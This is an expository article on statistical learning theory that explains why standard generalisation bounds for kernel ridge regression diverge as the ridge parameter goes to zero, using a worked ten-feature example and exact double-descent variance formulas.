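# Generalisation bounds for ridge regression as the ridge parameter goes to zero

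## What are ridge and ridgeless regression, and what does a generalisation bound promise?

Ridge regression estimates a function from noisy examples. It chooses the candidate function that minimises the average squared error on the examples plus a penalty on the function's size. The ridge parameter, λ, is the weight on the penalty. Kernel ridge regression is the same method in function spaces that may have infinitely many dimensions. Statisticians also call it regularised least squares and, in one special case, spline smoothing. Ridgeless regression is the limit of the method as λ goes to zero.

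A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on the error a fitted model makes on new inputs. Many such bounds for kernel ridge regression grow to infinity as λ goes to zero, even in cases where the error itself stays small. Distinguishing a poor fit from a weak proof requires exact definitions of the fit and the bound, most of which are standard.

### Kernels and the size of a function

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) of two inputs, usually read as their similarity. For any inputs x_1, …, x_n and any real numbers c_1, …, c_n, the sum Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) must also be nonnegative. The kernel matrix, written K without arguments, is the n × n matrix of the values K(x_i, x_j). Two common kernels on vectors are the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), and the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/h), where γ and h set the distance over which two inputs count as similar.

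Every kernel has exactly one function space belonging to it, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, build it in two steps. They start with all finite weighted sums f = Σ_i c_i K(·, x_i), where K(·, x_i) is the kernel with its second input held at x_i, and give each sum the squared norm

‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j).

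Then they add the limits of convergent sequences of such sums. In the completed space, the value of a function at a point is an inner product, f(x) = ⟨f, K(·, x)⟩. This is the "reproducing" property that gives the space its name. Therefore |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ‖f − g‖ √K(x, x), so two functions that are close in RKHS norm are close at every input where K(x, x) is moderate, which closeness in mean-square distance does not guarantee.

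The RKHS norm measures roughness as well as height, and the kernel eigenvalues show how. Suppose the inputs follow some probability distribution. Under mild conditions (a continuous kernel on a closed and bounded domain is enough) Mercer's theorem, from 1909, splits the kernel into

K(x, x′) = Σ_k μ_k φ_k(x) φ_k(x′).

The component functions φ_k are orthonormal under the data distribution: each φ_k² has mean one, and the product of two different components has mean zero. The eigenvalues μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … are positive weights. A function f = Σ_k θ_k φ_k in the space then has two different sizes, its mean square and its squared RKHS norm:

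E f(x)² = Σ_k θ_k²  and  ‖f‖² = Σ_k θ_k²/μ_k.

Division by μ_k gives components with small eigenvalues a large weight in the squared norm. Kanagawa and colleagues give an example with inputs distributed uniformly on the interval from 0 to 1. The components are sines and cosines, and a wave with m cycles has eigenvalue m^(−2s), where s is the smoothness order. At s = 1, a wave of ten cycles has 100 times the squared norm of a single-cycle wave of the same height, and at s = 2 it has 10,000 times. The φ_k and μ_k depend on the input distribution as well as on the kernel, so they change if the inputs follow a different distribution over the same domain, although the kernel and its norm do not.

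### The fit and its limit at zero ridge

Given n training pairs (x_i, y_i), kernel ridge regression minimises

(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ‖f‖²

over all functions f in the RKHS. Conventions differ here. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), for instance, omits the factor 1/n, so that its λ equals nλ in the present notation. The same work gives the usual reason for the penalty: plain least squares over a rich function space has infinitely many solutions, all of which fit the data as well as possible, and the penalty singles out one of them and makes it less sensitive to noise.

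The search runs over a possibly infinite-dimensional space, yet its result needs only n numbers. Split any candidate f into a weighted sum of the functions K(·, x_i) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property the remainder is zero at every training input. It therefore leaves the training error alone and only adds to the norm, so the minimiser has none. What is left is a problem in the weight vector a, namely to minimise (1/n)‖Ka − y‖² + λ aᵀKa, where y is the vector of labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives K(K + nλI)a = Ky, which a = (K + nλI)⁻¹y solves. With k_x for the vector of values K(x_i, x), the fitted function is

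f̂(x) = k_xᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y.

For any λ > 0 this is the unique minimiser, because adding nλ to the eigenvalues of K makes the matrix invertible even when K is not.

The fitted values at the training inputs are K(K + nλI)⁻¹y. Their component along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue s is s/(s + nλ) times the component of y. As λ goes to zero, this factor tends to one if s is positive, however small, and stays at zero if s is zero. The fitted values therefore converge to the labels for every possible y if and only if K has no zero eigenvalues.

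If K is invertible, the limit equals k_xᵀK⁻¹y and fits every label exactly, including the noise. A rich RKHS contains many functions that do this, and the limit is the one with the smallest norm. Kanagawa and colleagues explain this by dividing the objective by λ, which gives the training error a weight of 1/(nλ). As this weight grows, the error term becomes the constraint f(x_i) = y_i, and only the norm is left to minimise. Liang and Rakhlin (2018) start from this interpolant in *Just Interpolate*, and *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions* (2024) studies the same estimator.

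If K is singular, an exact fit may not exist. *An Identity for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2011) shows that, as the ridge parameter goes to zero, the sum of squared training errors tends to the squared length of the labels' projection onto the null space of K, the set of vectors that K sends to zero. For example, if two training points have the same input but labels 1 and 3, no function can take both values. The ridgeless fit predicts 2 at that input, so the squared errors sum to 2. In general, the ridge solution converges to the smallest-norm function among those with the least training error.

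The same limit can be written with p explicit features in place of a kernel. Let X be the n × p matrix of features and b the coefficient vector, with ‖b‖² as the penalty. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, write the ridge solution as (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy and its limit as (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy, where the superscript + marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero eigenvalues unchanged. When p is below n (the underparameterised case) and the columns of X are linearly independent, the limit is ordinary least squares, which usually does not fit every label exactly. When p is above n (the overparameterised case) and X has rank n, the limit interpolates. A ridgeless solution therefore does not always interpolate, although much of the literature treats the overparameterised case and uses "ridgeless"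 and "interpolating" almost interchangeably.

Gaussian process regression treats the unknown function as a random draw with covariance K(x, x′), and it produces exactly the ridge fit when λ equals the assumed noise variance divided by n. Setting λ = 0 therefore amounts to treating noisy labels as exact, which looks like an odd choice from a Bayesian view. Yet interpolating models often predict well. Large neural networks commonly reach zero training error, and Liang and Rakhlin found that zero ridge gave the best predictions on nearly all pairs of handwritten digits they tried. Hastie and colleagues note that gradient descent on the unpenalised squared error also converges to the ridgeless solution when it starts from zero with a small enough step. People therefore compute this fit without choosing a ridge, and a theory that excludes λ = 0 does not cover any of these models.

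### Excess risk, bias and variance

Defining the error requires a model of the labels, usually y_i = f*(x_i) + ε_i, where f* is the true function, or target, and the noise terms ε_i are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The excess risk is the expected squared distance between f̂(x) and f*(x) at a new input x, averaged over the noise in the training labels. Papers also call it test error, prediction risk or generalisation error. Its lowest possible value is zero because it excludes the noise in the new label. The expected squared error in predicting that label is higher by σ².

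The formula for f̂ is linear in y. The fit to noisy labels is therefore the fit to the clean values f*(x_i) plus the fit to the noise alone, and because the noise has mean zero the cross term between them averages out. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*, use this to define the two parts of the excess risk, and they allow λ = 0 from the start:

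- bias: the mean squared distance between f* and the fit to clean labels;
- variance: the mean square of the function one gets by fitting the noise alone.

Bias here is already a squared quantity. It can arise because the penalty shrinks the fit, or because the training inputs do not fully determine f*. Variance is proportional to σ².

A third source of error is the choice of kernel. A finite-rank kernel has only p nonzero eigenvalues, so its RKHS contains only combinations of φ_1, …, φ_p. Such kernels are common in practice. For example, refitting the last layer of a trained neural network to a new task, with the other layers frozen, is finite-rank ridge regression on the p features those layers supply. A target outside the RKHS splits into Σ_{k≤p} θ_k φ_k and a remainder orthogonal to every φ_k. No function in the RKHS can reproduce any of the remainder, so its mean square is a lower bound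 on the excess risk at every λ and every n. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Test Error of Finite-Rank Kernel Ridge Regression*, call this lower bound the finite rank error and count it as part of the bias. During training the remainder acts much like extra noise that depends on the input. More data averages out the error from label noise but does not reduce the finite rank error.

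### What an upper bound guarantees

The excess risk still depends on which training inputs were drawn, so a high-probability upper bound allows a small chance of failure. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training inputs, the excess risk is at most B, an expression in quantities such as n, λ, σ², the eigenvalues and ‖f*‖. In the finite-rank theorem of Cheng and colleagues, whose bounds stay finite at λ = 0, the failure probability is 2/n, or 0.2 per cent for a thousand samples. Even when the bound holds, it limits only the average over new inputs, and the error at one particular input can be far larger.

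B can depend on the data. Liang and Rakhlin, for example, give a bound computed from the training inputs. They suggest using it to certify that interpolation will succeed on a given dataset, provided one can guess upper limits for σ² and ‖f*‖. Other theorems hold only for "sufficiently large" n, or contain constants whose values nobody has worked out. These theorems describe how the error scales, but getting a numerical guarantee from them takes further work.

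B is also only an upper bound, so even if it tends to infinity as λ goes to zero, the excess risk may rise, fall or stay the same. Showing that the excess risk grows requires a lower bound or an exact calculation.

The bound B can be loose, meaning far above the true error, or vacuous, meaning at least as large as the error of always predicting zero, E f*(x)², which Hastie and colleagues call the null risk. If the true excess risk is 0.01 and the null risk is 1, a bound of 0.3 is loose by a factor of thirty but still shows that the fit beats predicting zero, while a bound of 5 does not. A vacuous bound need not be loose, however. For p independent features of equal variance, with p above n and both large, Hastie and colleagues show that the ridgeless fit does worse than predicting zero whenever σ² is at least the squared length of the true coefficient vector. Any correct bound for that case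 must be vacuous.

### An example with ten features

A small constructed example illustrates these definitions, and the theorems built on them, with numbers. Each input is a string of ten independent signs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and φ_k(x) is the k-th sign. The square of a sign is one and the product of two independent signs has mean zero, so the ten components are orthonormal as required. Every eigenvalue μ_k is 0.1. The kernel is K(x, x′) = 0.1 Σ_k φ_k(x)φ_k(x′), which is the number of places where two strings agree minus the number where they differ, divided by ten. Two strings that agree in seven places therefore have similarity (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

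The target is f* = Σ_k θ_k φ_k with θ_k² = 0.01 for each of the ten coefficients. It lies inside the RKHS, so the finite rank error is zero. The remaining quantities are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Samples, n | 1000 |
| Features, p | 10 |
| Squared RKHS norm of the target, Σθ_k²/μ_k | 10 × 0.01/0.1 = 1 |
| Error of always predicting zero, Σθ_k² | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 |
| Noise variance, σ² | 0.25 |

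The noise variance in the labels is 2.5 times the signal variance, but there are 100 samples for every coefficient.

The kernel matrix is 1000 × 1000 and has rank at most ten, so it is heavily singular and the ridgeless fit does not interpolate. It could not do so in any case. Only 1,024 different strings exist, about 490 pairs of training inputs coincide on average, and the labels within such a pair generally differ. Writing Φ for the 1000 × 10 matrix of signs, the ridge estimate of the coefficients is

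θ̂ = (ΦᵀΦ/n + 10λI)⁻¹ Φᵀy/n,

where the factor 10 is 1/μ_k. The matrix ΦᵀΦ/n has ones on its diagonal, and its other entries are averages of a thousand random signs, typically about 0.03 in size. To a good approximation, then, ridge regression multiplies each least-squares coefficient by 1/(1 + 10λ). At λ = 0.1 this halves the coefficients, at λ = 0.001 it takes one per cent off them, and at λ = 0 the fit is ordinary least squares in ten unknowns. Any bound on its excess risk that comes out at 0.1 or more is vacuous.

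## Why do standard bounds grow without limit as the ridge shrinks?

In the ten-feature example, ridge regression turns smoothly into least squares as λ goes to zero, but the upper bounds on its error from four standard proofs go to infinity. Each proof divides by λ at some step. A sharper calculation would divide by λ plus an eigenvalue that does not go to zero with λ.

Lecture notes by Wu (2025), *Theoretical Analysis of KRR*, distinguish two standard approaches. Empirical-process proofs bound the gap between training and test error for a whole class of functions, and they also work for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Integral-operator proofs start from the explicit ridge solution, which exists because the loss is squared. Stability arguments, a different approach, measure how much the fit depends on any single example.

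Some notation serves all of them. Write E f² for the mean square of a function over the input distribution and E_n f² for the average of f(x_i)² over the training inputs. Let R² be an upper limit on K(x, x), Y an upper limit on |y_i|, and J(f) the training objective. Because J is quadratic and f̂ minimises it, every f in the RKHS satisfies

J(f) − J(f̂) = E_n(f − f̂)² + λ‖f − f̂‖².

The right-hand side describes how steeply the objective rises around its minimum. Both the data and the penalty contribute to this rise. The 1/λ factor appears when a proof drops the data's contribution and keeps only the penalty's.

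In the ten-feature example, K(x, x) = 1, so R = 1. Let the noise be +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, which gives the stated variance of 0.25. The target is at most 1 in absolute value, so Y = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

### Bounding the norm of the fit

The ridge fit f̂ minimises the penalised objective J, so J(f̂) ≤ J(0). J(0) is the mean squared label, which is at most Y² when every label has absolute value at most Y. The penalty λ‖f̂‖² is one of the nonnegative terms in J(f̂), so it is also at most Y². This gives ‖f̂‖ ≤ Y/√λ, which grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

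This puts the fit inside a ball in the RKHS. The ball's Rademacher complexity measures how well its functions can match noise. It is the average, over random signs s_1, …, s_n, of the largest value of (1/n) Σ s_i f(x_i) over all f in the ball. By the reproducing property, this sum is the inner product of f with the function (1/n) Σ s_i K(·, x_i). The norm of that function averages at most R/√n, so a ball of radius B has complexity at most BR/√n.

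For a loss whose slope never exceeds L, a standard theorem limits the gap between test and training error to 2LBR/√n, plus a term for the failure probability. Functions in the ball can reach BR in size, so the squared error has slope up to L = 2(Y + BR). With B = Y/√λ the main term is

4Y²(1 + R/√λ) · R/√(λn),

which grows like Y²R²/(λ√n) when λ is small. The radius supplies one factor of 1/√λ and the slope of the loss supplies the other. In the ten-feature example the term is about 3.7 at λ = 0.1, while predicting zero for every noisy label costs only 0.35.

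Cheng and colleagues quote a bound of this type from a textbook by Mohri and colleagues and describe its constant as independent of λ. That is correct for a ball whose radius does not depend on λ. But the bound covers the ridge fit only if the ball is large enough to contain it. If Y/√λ is the only available estimate of the fit's norm, the bound depends on λ through the radius.

The estimate can be very poor. At λ = 0.001 in the example, the comparison with zero allows a squared norm of about 0.35/0.001 = 350. The actual squared norm is about 1. Comparing f̂ with the target instead of with zero shows where the slack lies:

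‖f̂‖² ≤ ‖f*‖² + E_n ε²/λ.

Without noise, the fit never has a larger norm than the target. With noise, the inequality allows the fit to have zero training error and a larger norm than the target. Ten coefficients cannot reproduce a thousand noise values, so the fit here cannot reach zero training error. A kernel with an invertible kernel matrix can reproduce the noise values, and the norm required depends on the eigenvalues of that matrix.

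### Replacing one training example

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) analyses the algorithm instead of the size of the function class. A method has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss at any point by at most β. Replacing an example then changes the loss by at most 2β.

Stability limits the gap between training and test error through a symmetry argument. A training point and a fresh point come from the same distribution and differ only in that the training set contains one of them. The average gap therefore equals the average change in loss at a point when it replaces another point in the training set, which is at most 2β. The argument holds however rich the class of functions is. Bousquet and Elisseeff give the example of nearest-neighbour methods, which are very stable even though theories based on the size of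 the class fail for them.

For ridge regression, let f̂ and f̂′ be the fits before and after replacing one example, and let h = f̂ − f̂′. Apply the identity for J once around each fit and add the results. The two objectives differ in only one of their n loss terms, so if L again limits the slope of the loss,

2λ‖h‖² ≤ 2LR‖h‖/n.

We have already dropped the E_n h² terms from the left-hand side. Dividing gives ‖h‖ ≤ LR/(nλ), so the loss at any point changes by at most L²R²/(nλ). Rudin (2003), in *Stability Analysis for Regularized Least Squares Regression*, quotes this constant from Bousquet and Elisseeff for the same objective. Here L is fixed. If the norm estimate Y/√λ is the only bound on the size of the predictions, then L² also grows like 1/λ, and the stability constant is of order 1/(nλ²).

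Bounds can also depend on higher powers of 1/λ. Rudin proves that the fit converges to the true function in RKHS norm if λ goes to zero slowly enough that nλ³ goes to infinity. The stability bound on the probability that training and test error differ by more than e is of order 1/(nλe²). To turn closeness of the objectives into a norm distance of at most d, Rudin needs e of order λd², so the bound becomes 1/(nλ³d⁴). The higher power is partly explained by the fact that convergence in RKHS norm is a stronger result than a small excess risk.

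Typical residuals in the ten-feature example have magnitude about 0.5, so we take L = 1. The proof then gives a bound of 0.001/λ on how far one replaced example can move the fit in RKHS norm. At λ = 0.001 this bound is 1, which equals the norm of the target. The bound is much smaller if we keep the data's contribution to the curvature. With 1000 samples and ten features, the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ/n typically lie between about 0.8 and 1.2, so E_n h² is at least about 0.08‖h‖². The divisor is then λ + 0.08 instead of λ, and even at zero ridge a replaced example moves the fit by at most about 0.0125.

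The fit can also become unstable in practice as the ridge shrinks. In *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, Liang and Barber (2025) list ridge regression among the methods that are stable by construction. They also cite experiments by Bian and Barber in which ordinary linear regression became unstable when n and p were about equal. In that case some eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ/n is close to zero, so without a ridge, small changes in the data can change the fit a lot.

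### A bound with explicit constants

Bach (2024), in *Learning Theory from First Principles*, gives a bound with every constant written out. It assumes that the target lies in the RKHS and that every noise term satisfies ε_i² ≤ σ². With probability at least 1 − τ,

E(f̂ − f*)² ≤ 4λ‖f*‖² + 8σ²R²(1 + 2 log(2/τ))/(λn),

provided that

n ≥ (4/3 + 8R²/λ) log(14R²/(λτ)).

This is Proposition 7.7 in the May 2025 version of the book. Cheng and colleagues cite it by an earlier number, 7.4, and read its two terms as bounds on bias and variance. Both the variance bound and the required sample size go to infinity as λ goes to zero.

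The proof has three steps. Let h = f̂ − f* and collect the noise into a single function, g = (1/n) Σ ε_i K(·, x_i). Setting the derivative of J to zero at f̂ gives

E_n h² + λ‖h‖² = ⟨g − λf*, h⟩.

The inner product is at most ‖g − λf*‖ ‖h‖. Since the left-hand side includes λ‖h‖², this gives E_n h² + λ‖h‖² ≤ ‖g − λf*‖²/λ. This step multiplies the noise term by 1/λ.

The second step moves from the training inputs to the whole distribution. If the sample size condition holds, then with high probability every h in the RKHS satisfies

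E_n h² + λ‖h‖² ≥ ½(E h² + λ‖h‖²).

Combining the two inequalities gives E h² ≤ 4‖g‖²/λ + 4λ‖f*‖². A concentration inequality then shows that ‖g‖² is at most 2σ²R²(1 + 2 log(2/τ))/n, which gives the stated bound.

For the ten-feature example with τ = 0.05, the variance bound is 0.0168/λ and the bias bound is 4λ. The table compares their sum with the approximate excess risk, which follows from multiplying each least-squares coefficient by 1/(1 + 10λ).

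| λ | Samples the theorem requires | Value of the bound | Approximate true excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 4.02 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 646 | 0.57 | 0.026 |
| 0.0675 | 998 | 0.52 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 8,206 | 1.72 | 0.0029 |
| 0.001 | about 100,000 | 16.8 | 0.0025 |

The bound is lowest at λ = 0.065, where it equals 0.518. Always predicting zero gives an error of 0.1, so the bound is vacuous at every λ. With 1000 samples, the theorem does not apply at λ = 0.065, because its sample size condition fails below about λ = 0.067. Cheng and colleagues print the condition with R²/(8λ) in place of 8R²/λ, which would lower that threshold to about 0.0015, but the calculation in Bach's proof gives 8R²/λ. It would take about 27,000 samples to bring the bound below 0.1, even with the best λ. Ordinary least squares on the original 1000 samples has an excess risk of about σ²p/n = 0.0025.

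Most of this gap comes from dividing by λ in the first step. The average of ‖g‖² is σ²R²/n = 0.00025. Dividing it by λ = 0.001 gives 0.25, whereas dividing it by the eigenvalue 0.1 gives 0.0025, the true ridgeless variance.

Bach's bound on the average error is much better, though it diverges too. Writing N(λ) = Σ μ_k/(μ_k + λ) for the effective dimension, it implies

average excess risk ≤ (σ²/n)(1 + R²/(λn)) N(λ) + λ(1 + R²/(λn))² ‖f*‖².

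Here N(λ) largely replaces R²/λ, and in the ten-feature example it never exceeds 10. The bound is about 0.008 at λ = 0.002, roughly three times the true value, but it rises to 0.04 at λ = 0.0001 and to 0.35 at λ = 0.00001. Both of its terms, including the bias term, eventually grow like 1/λ.

The remaining 1/λ comes from the way Bach relates the sample to a new input. The proof adds an (n+1)th input and uses the fact that all n + 1 are interchangeable. Taking the extra input x out again costs a factor 1 + c, where c is the largest value of

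h(x)²/(n E_n h² + nλ‖h‖²)

over functions h in the RKHS. Dropping E_n h² and using h(x)² ≤ R²‖h‖² gives c ≤ R²/(λn). In the example c is really about 0.01 at zero ridge, so the factor stays near 1.01.

With infinitely many features, the effective dimension N(λ) also diverges as λ goes to zero. If μ_k falls like k^(−α) for some α > 1, then N(λ) grows like λ^(−1/α). But the sample version, the sum of s/(s + nλ) over the eigenvalues s of K, never exceeds n. A proof that removed the factor 1 + R²/(λn) but kept N(λ) would still give an infinite bound at λ = 0.

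### How closely must the sample match the distribution?

The second step in Bach's proof compares the sample covariance operator with the true one. This step is central to the operator approach, which Caponnetto and De Vito made standard in 2007. It requires that no function have a much smaller mean square on the training inputs than under the input distribution. The ridge makes this requirement easier to meet because it adds λ‖h‖² to both sides of the comparison. The sample mean square of a function h can therefore be a poor estimate of the true one when the true one is small compared with λ‖h‖².

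The number of samples this takes depends on how much a single input can matter. Let

A(λ) = the largest value over x of Σ_k μ_k φ_k(x)²/(μ_k + λ).

The sum Σ_k μ_k φ_k(x)² / (μ_k + λ), averaged over inputs x, equals the effective dimension. Its largest value over x may be far higher, and the usual proof bounds that value by replacing every μ_k + λ with λ. Since Σ_k μ_k φ_k(x)² = K(x, x), which is at most R², the resulting bound is R²/λ. A matrix version of Bernstein's inequality then requires n to be at least of order (R²/λ) log(R²/λ), or equivalently λ to be at least of order R² log n / n.

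Without further assumptions, no proof of this kind can do much better. Suppose the inputs take m different values with equal probability, and K is 1 for equal inputs and 0 for different ones. Every eigenvalue is then 1/m. A sample needs about m log m draws to contain all m values. If it misses one, the function that is 1 at the missing value and 0 elsewhere has E_n h² = 0, E h² = 1/m and ‖h‖ = 1, so the comparison holds only if λ ≥ 1/m. With 1000 samples and 200 values, the sample misses 1.3 values on average, so λ must be at least 0.005, compared with log n / n = 0.0069.

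In this case, the ridgeless fit predicts the average label at each value in the sample and zero at values missing from the sample. Its excess risk is at most σ² plus a small contribution from the missing values, so the error stays bounded even though the comparison between sample and distribution fails.

In the ten-feature example, even the comparison still holds as λ goes to zero, because every φ_k(x)² equals 1 and so A(λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ), which is at most 10. Using 10 in place of R²/λ in Bach's calculation lowers the requirement to 646 samples for every λ, including λ = 0. The rise to 100,000 samples at λ = 0.001 comes entirely from bounding A(λ) by 1/λ.

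### Why ordinary eigenvalue estimates do not close the gap

The exact effect of small λ is easiest to see in the fit to the noise alone. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue s, a noise component of size e adds

s e²/(s + nλ)²

to the squared norm of the fitted function. Two simple upper limits hold: e²/s, and e²/(4nλ). The one with λ needs no knowledge of the data, and it goes to infinity. The one with s stays finite at zero ridge, but it requires a positive lower bound on s.

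A second theorem in Rudin's paper shows how much the choice matters. With the inputs fixed and the noise and ridge shrinking together, the theorem says that the fit converges to the smallest-norm function through the clean labels, provided that the noise shrinks faster than √λ. This condition is unnecessary. For fixed inputs, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue s of K is a positive constant, so the bound e²/s on the noise part goes to zero with the noise, however fast λ falls.

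When the inputs are random, so are the eigenvalues of K, and a proof has to bound them from below as n grows. Classical results guarantee that the k-th eigenvalue of K/n differs from μ_k by at most a constant times (Σ_j μ_j)/√n, the same error for every k. Barzilai and Shamir (2023) explain in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* why this is too weak. The μ_k usually fall faster than 1/k, so for most k the permitted error is far larger than μ_k, and the bound implies only that the k-th eigenvalue of K/n is at least zero, which is true of any kernel matrix.

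Suppose μ_k = 1/k² and the constant is one. The eigenvalues sum to about 1.64, so with 1000 samples the permitted error is 0.052. Only μ_1 to μ_4 are larger than that, so the other 996 eigenvalues of K/n get no positive lower bound. With a million samples, the error falls to 0.0016 and 24 eigenvalues get a positive lower bound. That number grows only like the fourth root of n, while an interpolating fit depends on all n eigenvalues.

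The ten-feature example is an exception because its eigenvalues are few and equal. The permitted error there is 1/√1000 = 0.032, well below their common value of 0.1, so all ten nonzero eigenvalues of K/n are at least 0.068. For an estimate to be useful for kernels with many small eigenvalues, its error must shrink with the eigenvalue. Barzilai and Shamir prove such relative bounds.

### Lower limits on the ridge in current work

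Many new theorems still require λ to stay above some level. Bayer and Kellermann (2026), in *Statistical guarantees for signature kernel ridge regression*, study a kernel that compares whole paths, such as price histories, through their iterated integrals. They follow Caponnetto and De Vito's approach. Their bound contains a term in 1/(λn) and holds with probability 1 − η only if

n ≥ 272 (C²/λ²) log(6/η),

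where C controls the moments of K(x, x). This puts λ at order 1/√n or above, a stricter limit than log n / n. With the values of the ten-feature example (C = 1 and η = 0.05), the condition requires λ ≥ 1.14 at n = 1000. Ridge regression would then keep only 8 per cent of each coefficient. Part of the reason is that the signature kernel is unbounded. Bayer and Kellermann note that this stops them from bringing the effective dimension into the bound.

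*Extending to Product Kernels* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs whose dimension grows with n and kernels that are products of one kernel per coordinate, such as the Gaussian. It gives upper and lower bounds on the excess risk that match up to constant factors. But its theorems assume that λ is much larger than 1/n, that the effective dimension is much smaller than n/log n, and that log n/(nλ²) is small compared with Σ_k μ_k²/(μ_k + λ)². None of these results covers λ = 0 at any finite n.

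Such limits do no harm when the best ridge lies above them. Bayer and Kellermann set λ at order 1/√n and obtain an excess risk of order 1/√n. In other cases the best ridge lies below the limit. Bach considers inputs of dimension d, a target with smoothness t and a kernel with smoothness s, where s is at least t. Balancing the bias and variance terms gives a ridge of order n^(−2s/(2t+d)), but the proof requires λ to be at least of order R²/n. The balanced ridge meets this condition only when s ≤ t + d/2. For a target with t = 1 in one dimension and a kernel with s = 3, balancing gives λ of order 1/n². With a thousand samples, that is about one millionth, while the proof requires at least about one thousandth. Bach notes that very smooth kernels such as the Gaussian do need smaller ridges in practice, and that a theory for them requires further assumptions.

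Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) face the same obstacle in *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*, where they follow the error all the way to interpolation. They attribute the lower limit on λ in earlier work by Li and colleagues to operator concentration. They report that when the dimension grows with n, the corresponding approximations hold only for ridges larger than the optimal one, and they use other arguments for smaller ridges and for λ = 0.

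## What does the true error do as the ridge goes to zero?

The true error has an exact formula in one simple model. Each input has p independent standard normal features, so their covariance matrix is the identity. The labels are a linear function of the features, with coefficient vector b*, plus noise of variance σ². The excess risk is then the expected squared distance between the fitted coefficients and b*, so always predicting zero has excess risk r² = ‖b*‖².

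### The exact variance

Suppose first that p < n. Least squares recovers b* exactly from noiseless labels, so the bias is zero and the error is all variance, equal to σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. The j-th entry is 1/d_j², where d_j is the distance from the j-th column of X to the span of the other columns. Only the part of the j-th column orthogonal to that span helps to estimate the j-th coefficient, because the other features can reproduce the rest.

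Each column is a random normal vector in n dimensions, and the other p − 1 columns span p − 1 of them. So d_j² is a sum of n − p + 1 squared standard normals, and the reciprocal of such a sum averages 1/(n − p − 1). Adding the p entries gives

variance = σ² p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2.

When p is above n, the rows of X take the place of the columns. The variance is then σ² times the sum of the n diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, each the reciprocal of a sum of p − n + 1 squared normals:

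variance = σ² n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

In the three remaining cases, p = n − 1, n and n + 1, the sum has only one or two terms, and it falls close to zero so often that its reciprocal has an infinite mean. Belkin, Hsu and Xu proved the formula for p above n in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019), and they credit the other formula to Breiman and Freedman (1983).

The table gives values for n = 100. Its last two columns, the bias and the smallest eigenvalue, come up below.

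| p | Variance divided by σ² | Bias divided by r² | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n (large-sample formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.112 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 0.086 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.0026 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 99 to 101 | infinite | below 0.01 | below 0.0001 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 0.0024 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.111 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

At p = n, the error is large on ordinary draws of the training inputs, not just on the very rare draws that could make its average infinite. With n = 100, each of the 100 diagonal entries is the reciprocal of one squared standard normal, and it exceeds 2.19 half the time. So in at least a third of draws, at least 25 of the entries exceed 2.19, which puts the variance above 54σ². Any valid bound on the ridgeless error at p = n = 100 must therefore exceed 54σ², unless it allows a failure probability of a third or more.

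### Small eigenvalues and the peak

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, write the ridgeless error for a given X as the bias plus

(σ²/n) Σ_i 1/s_i,

where the s_i are the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix XᵀX/n. An eigenvalue s belongs to a direction in feature space along which the training inputs have mean square s. If s is small, the training data hardly vary in that direction, and the noise moves the estimated coefficient a long way, with variance σ²/(ns). New inputs vary along the same direction with variance one, so all of this error reaches the predictions. At n = 100, an eigenvalue of 0.0026 contributes 3.8σ² by itself.

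The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices, puts the nonzero eigenvalues between (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))². The lower limit is zero at p = n and positive elsewhere, so the variance falls again once p passes n. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) traces the excess risk of gradient descent on least squares to the smallest positive eigenvalue, which falls and then rises as features are added.

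This is the mismatch between sample and distribution that the operator proofs account for. It had little effect in the earlier example with 200 input values, but near p = n it makes the true error large.

With a positive ridge, each term of the variance becomes (σ²/n) s/(s + λ)², which is at most σ²/(4nλ), with equality when s = λ. At p = n there are eigenvalues at every small scale, so the variance must grow as λ falls. Hastie and colleagues give a limiting formula for large n and p, which makes the variance approximately σ²/(2√λ) at p = n when λ is small. Lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the variance from 4.5σ² to 49.5σ², a factor of eleven. A bound proportional to 1/λ, like Bach's bound on the variance, rises by a factor of a hundred. So at p = n the variance does diverge, but more slowly than the bound. At p = n/10 the variance levels off near 0.11σ², so the bound diverges only because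 of how it is proved.

### Other features and omitted features

The peak does not depend on normal features. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves that the expected variance is at least

σ² p/(n + 1 − p) for p ≤ n, and σ² n/(p + 1 − n) for p ≥ n.

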